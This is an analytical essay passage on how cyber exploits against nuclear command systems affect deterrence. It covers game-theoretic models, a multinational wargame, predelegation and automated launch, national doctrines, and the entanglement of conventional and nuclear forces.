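The disclosure illustrates the commitment problem, because it gave North Korea a reason to search its missile programme for sabotage. Lindsay thinks later crises can become more dangerous if the target discovers such an operation. The target improves its defences and becomes harder to intimidate. It may also conclude that a rival that chose secret sabotage over an air strike is reluctant to fight.

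### Soper's game of chicken

Soper (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, turned parts of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument into mathematics at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. The model starts from the game of chicken, in which each of two states either stands firm or submits. There are four possible payoffs:

- *w* (win) goes to a state that stands firm while the other submits.
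- *c* (compromise) goes to each state if both submit.
- *s* (submit) goes to a state that submits while the other stands firm.
- *d* (nuclear war) goes to each state if both stand firm.

Each state prefers *w* to *c*, *c* to *s*, and *s* to *d*. Soper then adds a probability *p* that a state's cyberattack stops the other side's launch.

Suppose B stands firm, and A is deciding whether to do the same. If A's cyberattack works, A is better off by *w* − *c* for having stood firm. If it fails, A is worse off by *s* − *d*. Standing firm therefore pays when

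*p*(*w* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*s* − *d*),

which is the same as saying that *p* is above a threshold:

*p\** = (*s* − *d*) / ((*s* − *d*) + (*w* − *c*)).

If B submits, A does better by standing firm. Above the threshold, A should therefore stand firm whatever B does. The possibility that B has its own exploit reduces A's possible gain and loss in the same proportion, so it does not change the threshold.

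Let *w* = 10, *c* = 5 and *s* = 0. If nuclear war is a catastrophe, with *d* = −100, the threshold is 100/105, or about 0.95. If leaders regard war as no worse than *d* = −5, the threshold is 5/10, or 0.5. Soper expects real nuclear crises to resemble the first case, so an exploit would have to be extremely reliable to change the game.

If only one state is above its threshold, the other gives way and there is no war. Gartzke and Lindsay predict nearly the opposite. The predictions differ because each state in Soper's basic game knows exactly what the other can do.

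### Why the chance of war stays the same

Below the threshold, the game has three equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither state can do better by changing only its own. In two of them, one state stands firm, the other submits, and there is no war. In the third, a mixed equilibrium, each state chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

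Without cyberattacks, each state in the mixed equilibrium stands firm with probability 1 − *p\**. When *d* = −100, this probability is about 4.8 percent, so both states stand firm and nuclear war follows about 0.23 percent of the time.

Now suppose each state has an exploit that works half the time, so half of all launches fail. The chance of a full nuclear exchange is still 0.23 percent, because standing firm is less dangerous and both states do it more often. To keep its rival indifferent, each state now has to stand firm twice as often, about 9.5 percent of the time. Both therefore stand firm at once four times as often as before, but both launches get through in only a quarter of those cases.

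This odd result depends on what counts as a nuclear war. Soper assumes that if both sides stand firm, both launch, and counts the outcome as a general exchange only if both launches succeed. If only one succeeds, the payoffs in the basic game are the same as for an ordinary diplomatic victory and defeat, even though nuclear weapons have hit one country.

The table lists these outcomes for *d* = −100. The first three rows follow from Soper's equilibria. The last row is a variation in which one state has an exploit and the other, unaware of it, plays the original mixed strategy.

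| Situation | Both stand firm | Both attacks get through | Only one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an exploit | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0% |
| Both have exploits that work 50% of the time | 0.91% | 0.23% | 0.45% |
| Both have exploits that work 96% of the time | 100% | 0.16% | 7.7% |
| One secretly has an exploit that works 96% of the time | 4.8% | 0.19% | 4.6% |

The chance of a full exchange barely changes, but the chance that at least one nuclear attack gets through roughly triples in the second row and rises much more in the third. Soper correctly points out that a full exchange becomes less likely when both states are above the threshold, but that would be little comfort to the country that lost its ability to retaliate.

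The last row is closest to Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. The two states clash about 21 times as often as they would without the exploit, even though a full exchange is slightly less likely. Lindsay describes the same tradeoff, in which the attacker gains a way to limit the damage from a nuclear war but accepts a greater risk of starting one.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the payoffs are invented and leaders don't choose at random. Soper also accepts that the game of chicken is probably too simple to reveal much about how crises escalate.

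In a later version of the model, states raise the risk of war in stages, and being hit is as bad as a full exchange. A state's resolve, (*w* − *s*)/(*w* − *d*), is the largest risk of war it would run to win instead of submitting. With *d* = −100, this is about 9 percent. If one state gains an exploit that works half the time and its rival has none, the first state's resolve doubles to about 18 percent. The model thus quantifies how much bolder a secret exploit makes its owner, provided the owner believes the estimate of *p*.

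### Adding secrecy to the game

Soper also tried a version in which neither state knows how good the other's exploit is. Each state is either strong, with an exploit above the threshold, or weak, with one below it. Each state knows its own strength but only the probability that its rival is strong.

A strong state always stands firm. If both states think the other is unlikely to be strong, one of them stands firm even when it is weak, while the other does so only when it is strong. The two clash whenever the second is strong. If the first is weak, the clash is very close to the one Gartzke and Lindsay describe, because the first state would have submitted had it known the second was strong.

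If each state thinks the other is fairly likely to be strong, weak states submit, and only two strong states will clash. Soper works out these equilibria but does not calculate how likely war is in each. The extension supports Gartzke and Lindsay's central claim that secrecy can produce clashes that open knowledge would prevent. It also suggests that enough suspicion can make a weak state cautious again.

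The amount of suspicion needed to make a state back down depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose a state has almost no exploit of its own and faces a rival that stands firm only when strong, meaning that it has an exploit that works 96 percent of the time. Standing firm gains the state 5 if the rival is weak. If the rival is strong, the expected loss is only 4 under Soper's basic payoffs, because a country that is hit and cannot reply does no worse than one that submits. The state would therefore stand firm until it thought its rival was about 56 percent likely to be strong. If being hit meant a loss of 100, which seems more realistic, it would back down at about 5 percent.

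A government that takes the possibility seriously may therefore back down long before it has proof. The danger Gartzke and Lindsay describe is greatest for a government that has never seriously considered that its deterrent might fail, or whose officers have assured it that no intruder could get in.

### Would faster repair by AI help?

AI-assisted repair could shorten the life of exploits by fixing vulnerabilities that rivals were counting on. This would make exploits a worse basis for a bargaining strategy, but it would also give their owners a reason to use them sooner.

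Suppose an exploit works 99 percent of the time when new, and the attacker's confidence threshold is 95 percent. If there is a 2 percent chance each month that the target closes the hole without the attacker noticing, the attacker's confidence drops below the threshold after about two months. If AI raises that chance to 20 percent, the drop takes about five days. The attacker could go back in to check that the hole is still open, but each visit risks discovery. A government that expects war to be catastrophic would have little reason to rely on such an exploit in a crisis that might last for weeks.

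With a threshold of 0.5, the exploit would stay above it for about three months even at the faster rate. A leader who thought war was tolerable or inevitable would then have time to use the exploit and a reason to hurry. Lindsay describes similar pressure during a war, when damage and the switch to wartime procedures change the systems an attacker has studied. Rapid patching could create that pressure before fighting begins.

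On balance, steadily repairing vulnerabilities in peacetime is probably stabilising, because it discourages governments from depending on exploits. A burst of repairs during a crisis is riskier, since a rival may see its advantage disappearing. AI could help an attacker replace a lost exploit, but the attacker would still need access to the target to use the new one.

Slow certification would limit these benefits. If AI found signs of an intruder in a nuclear system during a crisis, the government would know its deterrent might be impaired but might not be able to repair it before the crisis ended.

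## The pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them

Use-or-lose pressure is the incentive to use nuclear weapons early for fear of soon being unable to use them. A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command system, and cannot repair the damage before a crisis ends, may consider firing its weapons while it still can. This worry predates hacking. Schneider and colleagues quote a 1987 warning by Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, that the superpowers could become so afraid for their command systems that they would seriously consider striking first.

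### What a leader would have to believe

Striking first makes sense only if a leader holds three beliefs. The leader must think that the command system is failing, so the country may soon be unable to retaliate. The leader must also expect a nuclear attack, because otherwise the country could wait for engineers to repair the system. Finally, the leader must believe that striking first is better than waiting, even though the rival will probably retaliate with its surviving weapons.

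An example with invented numbers shows how these beliefs combine. Suppose a country would suffer a loss of 100 if its rival attacked while the country's weapons were disabled. If it struck first, it would destroy some of the rival's weapons and suffer a loss of 80 from the rest. If it waited and no attack came, it would lose nothing.

If the leader estimates the probability of an imminent attack as *q*, waiting has an expected loss of 100*q*, while striking first has a loss of 80 whatever the rival was planning. Striking first therefore looks better only if the leader is more than 80 percent sure of an attack (100*q* > 80).

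If the country has its own exploit that blocks much of the rival's retaliation, its loss after striking first falls to 40, and the threshold falls to 40 percent. A leader who put the chance of an attack at 50 percent would then strike first, but would wait without the exploit.

The threshold is always the loss after striking first divided by the loss from being struck while disarmed. The table shows the threshold for some variations.

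| Situation | Expected loss after trying to strike first | Belief in attack needed to strike first |
|---|---|---|
| The rival can retaliate almost in full | 98 | 98% |
| The country's own launch order fails half the time, and a failed attempt provokes the attack | 90 | 90% |
| Basic case | 80 | 80% |
| The country has an exploit that works half the time | 60 | 60% |
| The country has an exploit that always works | 40 | 40% |

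The top row describes a rival with a secure second-strike capability. The second row describes a weakness in the use-or-lose argument. Damage to the command system that makes a leader want to strike first might also prevent the order from getting through.

In the last two rows, overconfidence makes the leader much readier to strike first. If an exploit works half the time but the leader thinks it works 95 percent of the time, the leader will strike first on believing that an attack is 42 percent likely. With an accurate estimate, the leader would wait until that likelihood reached 60 percent.

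The example allows only two choices. A real leader could also disperse the missiles, call the rival, make a concession, or give lower commanders authority to retaliate. Some of these choices would change the probability of attack, since a rival that sees missiles dispersing may conclude that it is about to be attacked.

Schneider considers North Korea a state that would need only "a small nudge" to use its weapons pre-emptively. But North Korea could not disarm the United States, so by the logic of the example it should wait until an attack was almost certain. Its leaders would need another reason to strike first, such as the hope that a few nuclear explosions would frighten the United States into stopping a war that was about to destroy the regime.

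### A wargame with 580 players

Schneider complains that too much writing on this subject relies on unfounded guesses about how leaders would react to cyber threats. The wargame she ran with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer is the most direct attempt to replace those guesses with evidence. It compared three predictions: fear about a vulnerability might push teams to strike early, doubt about cyber operations might make them cautious, or misplaced confidence in an exploit might make them aggressive.

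The organisers ran the game 12 times, at universities, military colleges and a US weapons laboratory, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online. The 580 players formed 115 teams. About 71 percent of the players were American, and 56 percent had at least 15 years of professional experience. Around 15 percent considered themselves cyber experts and 16 percent nuclear experts.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State, with a head of state, a defence minister and other advisers. Its neighbour, Other State, was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed part of Our State, declared the territory its own and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded Our State and mobilised its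 nuclear forces, and players learned that it was considering using nuclear weapons pre-emptively.

The organisers randomly assigned each team to have an exploit against Other State's nuclear command, a vulnerability in its own, both, or neither. The handout on the exploit described it as fairly covert, very likely to succeed, and able to cut off Other State's ability to launch, but nobody knew how long the access or the effect would last. The handout on the vulnerability used almost the same words about an exploit that Other State held, and added that it was unclear how to remove the weakness. For each scenario, the team chose from 16 possible actions and wrote a plan explaining its choices, and the players then filled in individual surveys.

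No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with an exploit did.

| Team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | roughly half as many | 92% | 11% |
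| Vulnerability only | 28% | none to use | none to use | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none to use | none to use | 0% |

A much larger share of teams, 81 percent, went on alert in the second scenario. Almost 90 percent of the teams with exploits did so, while teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to.

A vulnerability mostly made players more cautious. Among those whose team had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it had restrained their nuclear choices. One player reported doubts about whether "our nuclear deterrence was real". In the written plans, no team gave fear about a vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

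### Why the danger seemed to come from confidence

The exploit also encouraged teams to attack Other State's nuclear forces by other means. In the second scenario, the plans of 43 teams explicitly described a counterforce campaign. Twenty relied on a cyberattack on nuclear command, and another 19 combined one with air strikes, special forces or other conventional attacks. Only four planned a conventional campaign without a cyberattack. This is close to what Gartzke and Lindsay's cyber commitment problem would predict, because a state that cannot use its exploit as a threat has a reason to use it with other weapons before it expires.

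Schneider and colleagues think these players were overconfident, partly because they treated two nearly identical handouts differently. Players with an exploit tended to believe it would work, but many teams with a vulnerability planned to patch it, even though nobody knew how, according to their handout.

The behaviour of teams without an exploit is better evidence. In the second scenario, a little over 30 percent of them still included a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command in their plans, and many made it central. The game had given them no reason to think they could do this, so they must have already believed it was possible.

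Players also thought a cyberattack on nuclear command was less likely to cause escalation than an air strike, because it was covert and hard to trace. The most common reason they gave for using the exploit was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Few seem to have thought much about how Other State would view the attack if it noticed. Among the minority who held back, some cited the risk of nuclear retaliation, and others wanted to save the exploit for later.

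In the first scenario, having a vulnerability of their own deterred some teams from using the exploit, and teams with a vulnerability used it about half as often as teams without one. This restraint disappeared in the second scenario. Several teams with both the exploit and a vulnerability said the vulnerability had pushed them to attack, because they had to assume their own command system was compromised and wanted to buy time. Fear contributed to these teams' decisions to launch a cyberattack, but it did not lead directly to a nuclear attack.

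### How far to trust the result

Few teams used nuclear weapons. If the four conditions were about equal in size, roughly six teams with only an exploit did so, along with three that had both an exploit and a vulnerability. If exploits had made no difference, the chance of all nine teams having one would have been about 1 in 500, so the exploit probably mattered in this game. The gap between 21 and 11 percent could easily be luck, because two equally aggressive groups would split nine cases at least as unevenly as six to three about half the time.

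Schneider and colleagues made the exploit extreme to maximise the chance of seeing an effect, because earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour in a crisis. They acknowledge that such an exploit is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a highly centralised command system with very few backups.

This choice makes the finding about vulnerabilities more convincing, because even an extreme weakness did not push teams into striking first. It makes the finding about exploits less convincing, because players who trusted the exploit were partly believing the organisers' description of it as very likely to succeed. Real leaders would hear about a weaker exploit, probably with more warnings, and might trust it less.

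The game also tested only part of the use-or-lose argument. Teams learned that Other State could attack their command system, but no attack happened, so nobody had to decide what to do as the system failed. Some of the apparent restraint may have been helplessness. One player, for example, thought Other State's exploit would prevent the team from launching. That fits the point that a failing command system also puts a state's ability to strike first at risk, but it is a less reassuring reason for restraint than a moral objection to nuclear war.

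Teams did not play against a live opponent or learn the results of their choices, so a team that used its exploit never saw Other State panic or retaliate. The two countries were also equally strong, so the game offers little evidence about a confrontation between the United States and North Korea. In the surveys, at least 40 percent of players said they would have used cyber operations more if the opponent had been either stronger or weaker.

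Most players had never held high office, although the online version attracted at least one former head of state. Because no lives were at risk, players may also have been bolder or more careless than real leaders would be. But only 9 percent of teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, and one player reported being "overruled and impeached" by teammates for wanting to use them.

The wargame is reasonable evidence that people who know they are vulnerable do not automatically use nuclear weapons, and that people find it very hard not to use an exploit against a rival's nuclear command. It is much weaker evidence of how often real crises would end in nuclear use.

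### Handing over authority to retaliate

Some teams with a vulnerability sought to protect their deterrent by giving lower commanders authority to launch or planning to automate the launch. Schneider and colleagues regard this as the second danger. One team authorized commanders in advance to retaliate if Other State launched a nuclear attack or successfully attacked Our State's nuclear command, and planned to tell Other State that it had done so. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own after a nuclear attack or if the country lost the war.

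Predelegation can reduce use-or-lose pressure, because a leader can wait if commanders are able to retaliate without hearing from the capital. The teams wanted to publicise their plans so that Other State would expect less benefit from its exploit.

Delegating launch authority allows more people to start a nuclear war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader gives this authority to 20 commanders during a crisis, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake or without good reason. The chance that at least one of them does is about 2 percent. Delegation reduces the risk of being disarmed but raises the risk of accidental war, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely a disarming attack actually was.

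The conditions for using the authority also matter. Commanders who may fire only after a nuclear explosion on their own territory can check for a fairly definite event, but those who may fire after an attack on the command system have to decide whether lost communications are due to an attack or to a fault, such as the circuit-card failure in Wyoming in 2010. The wargame team that told its commanders to respond to a successful attack on nuclear command with nuclear weapons made a cyber intrusion a possible trigger for nuclear war.

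The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, had stricter conditions. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked once someone had switched it on. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker.

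An intruder who only cut the link should not have been able to trigger a launch through Perimeter, because its sensors would have found no explosion and a person in the bunker still had to act. Falsifying the sensor readings as well could have removed the first protection. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Perimeter may still be active in some form, but it is not publicly known whether Russia has kept the same conditions for launch.

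They also count hacking among the main objections to automating launches. An intruder might try to make an automated system fire or stop it from retaliating, so a system built to solve cyber vulnerability would itself need protection from the same intruders. A fully automatic system would also have no official in a bunker to question a strange reading. If it relied on machine learning, it would be hard to inspect how it reached a decision.

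A few Americans want a similar system anyway. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own "dead hand" to deter attacks on Washington. Schneider and colleagues would rather make command networks harder to disable by relying less on central hubs and adding routes between command posts. They expect attackers who doubt their exploits will work to be less tempted to use them, and their finding that doubt encourages restraint supports this. Making networks harder to disable would also leave the launch decision with the people who hold it now.

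### Automation as a threat

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten a rival. Threats to start a nuclear war are hard to believe when the state making them would also be destroyed. A leader can make such a threat more believable by giving up the power to back down, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automatic launch system removes that power more completely than a promise or an alert does, because a computer does not take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to.

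They tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain, two with members of the public (800 and about 1,060 respondents) and one with 117 members of Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe the experiments in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper. Respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. They first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin that NATO should not use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, and then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO did so.

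In one version of the explicit threat, Putin would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch as soon as Russia's early-warning system detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the second they had also confirmed that Russia had switched the AI system on. Each member of the public read one version, while the members of Parliament read both.

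Making the threat explicit changed responses considerably in the first experiment. After the vague warning, 35 percent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54 to 45 percent.

Respondents who read about the automatic system put the probability of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty percent of the first group strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 percent of the second.

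The first experiment used strong wording, telling respondents that a computer and not Putin would have the final word. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the other two experiments, which made the difference between the two threats less stark. They describe the combined evidence from the three experiments as "somewhat inconsistent", though each supported the idea in at least some way. Members of the public thought an automatic system was more likely to cause an accidental launch, but the members of Parliament did not.

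These results show what people say after reading a short story. The story left out the hardest part of the problem, which is that a real Russian leader would have to convince NATO that the system was on and that nobody could override it. NATO governments might suspect a bluff, particularly as a sensible leader would want a hidden way to switch the system off. They might also try to hack it. The threat would frighten them less if they thought they could disable the system, but a botched attempt would make it much more dangerous.

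The experiments still suggest that a state worried about cyberattacks on its command system could have reason to automate, both to ensure retaliation and to get its way in a crisis. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control, while Russia has not. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an article from the Arms Control Association, notes that there are no agreed definitions or rules for keeping a "human in the loop". A promise of human control also does not rule out predelegation, since the missile commanders given launch authority would be human.

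### Declared responses to attacks on nuclear command

Governments can try to deter attacks on their command systems by announcing that they might answer with nuclear weapons. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, but that these could include major non-nuclear attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration referred more vaguely to a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic consequences.

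Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, has a comparable condition. It allows Russia to use nuclear weapons in response to an enemy's actions against critical state or military facilities if disabling them would disrupt retaliation by its nuclear forces. The condition does not mention cyberattacks, but the word "actions" is broad enough to cover them.

Both the 2018 American text and the Russian one permit a nuclear response without requiring it. Neither specifies how much damage an intrusion would have to do to qualify, or whether gaining access alone would be enough. This vagueness may discourage rivals from experimenting with intrusions, but it also gives officials in a crisis little guidance about which ones the other side would tolerate.

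North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 is more alarming. Under it, if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command and control, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", and interprets the provision as an attempt to deter attacks meant to kill Kim Jong Un. Unlike Perimeter, which requires a nuclear explosion first, this wording does not limit the trigger to nuclear or even physical attacks, so a serious cyberattack could qualify.

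The mention of a plan decided in advance suggests that "automatically" refers to standing orders that officers would carry out, not necessarily to a launch by machine. *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, says analysts feared that delegating launch authority to lower commanders could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely.

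North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026. Its article on nuclear command, translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), gives command of the nuclear forces to Kim as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the top state body, and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. This permits predelegation but does not mention an automatic strike. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* presented automatic retaliation as a new constitutional requirement, but the sentence it quoted closely matches the 2022 law.

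South Korea's government released a copy of North Korea's revised constitution in May, and North Korea published the full text itself on 10 November. Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* that the full text confirmed earlier accounts of Kim's greater authority.

Specialists disagree about how new the arrangement is. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says this is the first time North Korea has mentioned delegating nuclear command. 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, considers it highly probable in its *Quick Take* (2026) that the article only makes existing plans public, since the 2022 law already implied something similar. The second view seems more likely, because an order to strike when Kim can no longer command makes little sense unless somebody else can carry it out.

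North Korea has an obvious reason to delegate launch authority, because South Korea plans precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and leaders if a nuclear attack seems imminent. North Korea is also spreading its weapons across more kinds of launcher, and crews hiding in remote areas may lose contact with the capital. But 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes a conflict between using the arsenal effectively and preserving Kim's highly personal system of rule. A dictator who fears his own generals may hesitate to give them launch authority until a war has started. He would then be delegating when communications were least reliable and officers had the least time to check what was happening.

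## Conventional and nuclear forces on the same networks

A state can damage its rival's nuclear command system while trying only to win a conventional war, because nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, radars, communications and bases. Schneider's table of network types links this entanglement to inadvertent and accidental nuclear use. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes the trend towards entanglement as arguably more concerning than adding AI to nuclear command.

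### What the forces share

The clearest example is US infrared satellites, which warn of nuclear attack and also detect conventional missiles fired at targets in Europe or Asia, giving local defences time to prepare. Communications satellites, which also carry conventional traffic, would be the preferred way to send a president's order to use nuclear weapons, according to Defense One's *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (2021).

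Some ground-based warning radars also serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. Acton (2019) writes in *For Better or for Worse* that the US warning radar at Fylingdales in Britain is likely to help defend against conventional missiles, and that other radars could gain this role as the range of such missiles increases. Russia's warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites.

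China's nuclear and conventional forces share the DF-26, a mobile missile that can reach Guam and carry either kind of warhead. A US Defense Intelligence Agency report covered by The Washington Times shows a hinged door through which crews can load either one. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, report that China has further expanded its DF-26 force, which seems to have completely replaced the older DF-21 in the nuclear role.

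Nuclear and conventional units also report to the same regional headquarters. In a table of Chinese missile brigades published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), three of the eight brigades under Base 61, in the south-east near Taiwan, have a nuclear role. An attack on Base 61's headquarters or its communications could therefore affect both nuclear and conventional missiles.

In an interview reported in Brown's *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, James Acton describes two ways to misidentify a DF-26. If American analysts mistook conventional missiles for nuclear ones, they would think China had sharply escalated the war. If they mistook nuclear missiles for conventional ones, US forces might destroy nuclear missiles while hunting for conventional ones. The second mistake is less likely while China stores nearly all its nuclear warheads away from the launchers. It would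 become more likely if China issued warheads to its missile units in a crisis.

### Why states share systems

*Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists convenience, lower cost and flexibility as reasons decision-makers increasingly use nuclear warning and communications systems for conventional operations. Sharing lowers costs because a satellite that can detect a long-range missile's engines can often detect a shorter-range missile too, so a second set of satellites would duplicate much of the work.

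The Soviet Union based nuclear and conventional forces together for economic and administrative reasons, and Russia still does, according to a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

It is less clear whether China mixed its forces to deter attack. The Diplomat (2020) treats the DF-26's ambiguity as deliberate and cites a Chinese television report that boasted of a missile's dual role. Bahney and Péczeli, in *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, think China probably did not mix its forces as a deterrent but has since discovered the benefits. Both could be partly right, since a government can adopt an arrangement for convenience and later keep it for strategic reasons. Separating the forces now might make China's conventional missiles look like safer targets.

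### Acton's three mechanisms

The most influential account of the danger is Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). It examines what Acton calls incidental attacks, in which a state attacks shared sensors or communications to win a conventional war and weakens its rival's nuclear command system in the process. The paper describes three ways such an attack could lead to escalation.

- **Crisis instability:** The victim thinks the attacker is trying to destroy its ability to retaliate. This mainly concerns China and Russia, which have long feared an American first strike.
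- **Misinterpreted warning:** The victim thinks the attacker is clearing the way for its own nuclear strike. This mainly concerns the United States.
- **The damage-limitation window:** The victim does not expect a nuclear strike yet, but fears losing the sensors it would need to limit the damage from one later. The United States plans to do this by destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting others in flight. It might feel pressure to act while it still had the means.

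In a preface added later, Acton says he does not believe the United States could disarm China or Russia, although the third mechanism seems to imply that it could. He thinks that damage-limitation operations would almost certainly fail, but that leaders might not understand this and might be reluctant to give up the option.

Acton does not expect an incidental attack to lead straight to a nuclear launch. In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, a brief for Harvard University's Belfer Center, he considers other responses more likely, such as nuclear threats, the dispersal of mobile missiles, and conventional strikes deeper inside the attacker's territory. The attacker could in turn misread any of these.

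He gives four reasons why the risk is growing. Non-nuclear weapons are getting better at damaging command systems, and nuclear forces rely more on shared equipment. The United States also cut backups after the Cold War to save money, and American, Russian and Chinese war plans increasingly call for attacks on an opponent's command systems.

### A war over the Baltic states

Acton describes how Russia might attack American warning satellites during a war in Europe. The table extends his scenario by a few steps. In the scenario, Russia has invaded the Baltic states, and NATO is trying to bring in reinforcements.

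| Event | What Russian leaders know | What American leaders know |
|---|---|---|
| Russia fires conventional missiles at European ports, and NATO intercepts many of them | Their missiles are conventional, and US satellites are helping NATO to stop them | Every missile so far has been conventional |
| Russia disables several of the satellites | They want more conventional missiles to get through | They have lost satellites that would also warn of a nuclear attack on the United States |
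| The United States bombs anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia | American attacks have reached areas they had previously spared | They want to protect their remaining satellites |
| Russia disperses its mobile nuclear missiles | They want the missiles to survive a first strike | Russian nuclear missiles are leaving their bases |

Each government knows its own purpose but has to infer the other's from its actions. Russian commanders would see disabling the satellites as a way to defeat missile defences in Europe. American officials could take it as preparation for a limited nuclear strike on the United States, because the same satellites support US defences against such a strike.

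Losing the satellites would also leave the president less time to respond, because the first warning would come from radar, roughly ten minutes later in Blair's timeline.

By the third row, American leaders may fear that a nuclear strike is coming, while Russian leaders may see the raids as the start of a campaign against their nuclear forces. If the United States also attacked Russia's warning satellites, Russia might begin preparing its long-range missiles for launch. But according to a summary of Russian specialists' views in Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, Russia would probably not launch them until ground radars confirmed an attack or were destroyed. In that situation, an American raid on those radars to protect satellites would be extremely dangerous.

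Either government could still stop this sequence. American leaders would know that Russia had a good conventional reason to attack the satellites, and submarines at sea would let them wait. They would be more likely to remember this if someone had raised the problem before the war. Acton's main recommendation is to make a senior Pentagon official responsible for raising it.

### What cyber operations add

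An intruder in a military network may see only encrypted messages and be unable to tell which ones concern nuclear forces, whereas a pilot who bombs a warning radar can at least know that it is a radar. Bahney and Péczeli warn that an intrusion's effects on nuclear forces may be so obscure that military planners don't foresee them and civilian leaders don't understand them.

The victim would also find it harder to assess the damage from an intrusion than from an air raid, because engineers would have to check every machine the intruder might have reached. Disconnecting a shared network to do so could interrupt nuclear communications. If leaders didn't know whether the intruder had reached nuclear systems, they might have to assume those systems were compromised. Even spying on a shared network could look like preparation for an attack.

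Cyberattacks on shared networks could also come before any shooting starts, when neither side has yet decided to fight. Bahney and Péczeli expect governments in a crisis to be tempted by reversible or regionally limited cyberattacks on command systems, because these cause no direct casualties and the public is unlikely to see them.

The attack on the Viasat satellite internet network shows how effects can spread beyond the intended target. It happened on 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The attackers were probably targeting the Ukrainian military's communications, according to *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026). Viasat, an American company, said the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, although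 they kept generating electricity.

Viasat's network was not part of a nuclear command system. The attackers used the network's own management system to disable many modems at once, including some outside Ukraine, rather than a worm that spread from modem to modem. It is not publicly known whether they tried to limit the attack to Ukraine.

An attack like the one on Viasat could have much worse consequences on a network that also carried nuclear orders, even if the attackers wanted only to disrupt an army. Viasat published its account nearly five weeks after the attack, and the leaders of a nuclear-armed state could not wait that long for an explanation. However, the case is also somewhat reassuring, because NATO governments condemned the attack but did not respond with force.

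### Does entanglement endanger or deter?

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) argue that fears about entanglement are exaggerated. In their view, leaders who fear losing their nuclear weapons have safer options, such as negotiating or hiding mobile missiles, than starting a nuclear war with a country that can retaliate.

They also doubt that leaders would have time to act on the fear. If radar detects a bomber 100 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, the defender has six minutes to identify it, reach its leaders, get a decision and launch. By then the bomber will have dropped conventional bombs, or none, and the leaders can call off any nuclear response.

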